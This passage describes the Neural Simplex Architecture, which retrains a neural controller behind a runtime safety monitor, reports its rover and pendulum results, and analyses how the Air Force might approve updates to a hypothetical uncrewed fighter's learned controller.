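All of these proposals keep the weights fixed during flight. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let them change under the protection of a monitor. In the original simplex architecture, the backup controller stays in command until a person re-enables the unverified controller. Phan and colleagues use that time to retrain the network, then return command to it automatically:

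1. The monitor rejects a command and the backup takes over, as in any simplex system.
2. The training program records the rejected command with a large penalty.
3. While the backup steers, the network continues to propose commands in "shadow mode", which means that nothing carries them out. The program simulates where each would have led, scores it and adjusts the weights.
4. The monitor returns command to the network when a simulation shows that it could steer for a set time without another intervention. A simpler version returns command once the vehicle is far enough from danger.

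If θ<sub>t</sub> stands for all the weights at step t, the rule is

θ<sub>t</sub> = retrain(θ<sub>t−1</sub>) while the backup is in command

θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t−1</sub> while the network is in command

The weights therefore never change while the network is steering. The monitor still checks every command once the network resumes steering, so a bad update causes more interventions but doesn't compromise safety.

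Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, each from a random starting position. These runs provided about 71,000 updates. They then ran four versions of the network from the same 1,000 new starting positions, with the backup and retraining turned off.

| Updates since initial training | Runs in which the monitor would have intervened | Runs that reached the time limit | Runs that reached the target |
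|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

By the end, the network was better on all three measures. Partway through, it needed fewer interventions but ran out of time more often. Engineers who looked only at interventions would have missed the increase in timeouts. Similarly, an aircraft controller could become more reliable at avoiding the ground but waste fuel.

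In a simulation of balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues also found that a network's training examples affected whether it gave safe commands on its own. Some networks learned only from the backup's corrected commands and were never penalized for their own bad ones. When tested without correction, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks that had been penalized gave none. This supports the earlier concern that a network trained with its monitor switched on may come to depend on the monitor.

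The method would be harder to use on a fighter. It assumes the controllers have access to the vehicle's full state, and it simulates the rejected commands with a model, so the network would learn the model's errors. Each recovery would also provide little training. At 50 updates a second, a five-second pull-up allows 250 updates, so matching the rover's 71,000 would take about 280 recoveries. Keeping the backup in command for longer would allow more updates, but the aircraft would not be doing its mission during that time.

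### Four updates under the present rules

The table shows how the Air Force would probably handle four updates to a hypothetical uncrewed fighter. The aircraft has a learned mission network behind a verified monitor and is approved for speeds up to 250 m/s.

| Update | Likely approval | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same interface | A delegated engineer, if the monitor's existing evidence counts and keeps the risk at medium or below | Monitor verification, recovery tests and interface tests | Network performance, proofs about its behaviour and intervention rate |
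| Faster, harder tactics | Technical airworthiness authority | Monitor code and recovery tests at the old speeds | Recovery heights, structural loads and network tests under the new conditions |
| Smaller monitor buffer | The authority that approved the original limit, or a higher one | Monitor code, measured recovery heights and tests of the network alone | The argument that the buffer covers all errors, and the intervention rate |
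| Learning on board | No standard procedure | Monitor verification, if learning can't alter or slow the monitor | All evidence about the network's behaviour, after every change |

Changing only the network's weights can change the level of approval required. Suppose the monitor fails to recover the aircraft once in 100,000 interventions and the old network triggers it once every 20 hours. The aircraft then crashes about once in 2 million hours, which is a medium risk. If the new network triggers the monitor every five hours, the aircraft crashes about once in 500,000 hours, which is a serious risk and makes the modification reportable. The evidence about each recovery still applies, but the crash rate has to be recalculated. The programme would therefore need a good estimate of the new intervention rate before choosing the approval route.

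Suppose the developers want the aircraft to fly at 300 m/s for the faster tactics. By the earlier calculation, recovery from a 60-degree dive would take 1,407 m instead of 1,013 m. The old recovery tests would still be useful for checking the monitor's software, but engineers would need new tests at the higher speed. Harder turns would also add fatigue damage, even at speeds the authority had already approved. If fatigue damage rises with the fourth power of load, a common rule of thumb, a 7 g turn does nearly four times as much damage as a 5 g turn. The aircraft could therefore use up its approved service life too quickly while staying within every limit in flight.

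Changing the monitor's buffer might mean editing a single number, with no change to the code or the network. Suppose engineers add a 150 m buffer to the 338 m needed for recovery from a 30-degree dive. If the total height error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 m, it will exceed the buffer about once in 3.5 million recoveries. Reducing the buffer to 100 m raises this to about once in 2,300, roughly 1,500 times as often. Real errors, especially the largest, may not follow this distribution, but a small change to a limit can matter more than retraining the whole network. The US Air Force lets a delegated engineer relax a limit only if a delegated engineer originally approved it and the change doesn't create a serious or high risk.

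Onboard learning conflicts with the Department of the Air Force's requirement that a modified aircraft be assessed and approved before it flies. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own recoveries, the fleet could soon have 500 different networks. Engineers could no longer combine the fleet's flying hours as evidence about one version, or reproduce one aircraft's fault by testing another.

For now, a more practical approach is to collect data in flight and retrain the network on the ground, as EASA has proposed for civil aircraft. Each aircraft could record the commands that its monitor rejected, and developers could use the combined recordings to retrain one network for the whole fleet. The Air Force could then assess the retrained network as new weights behind the same interface.
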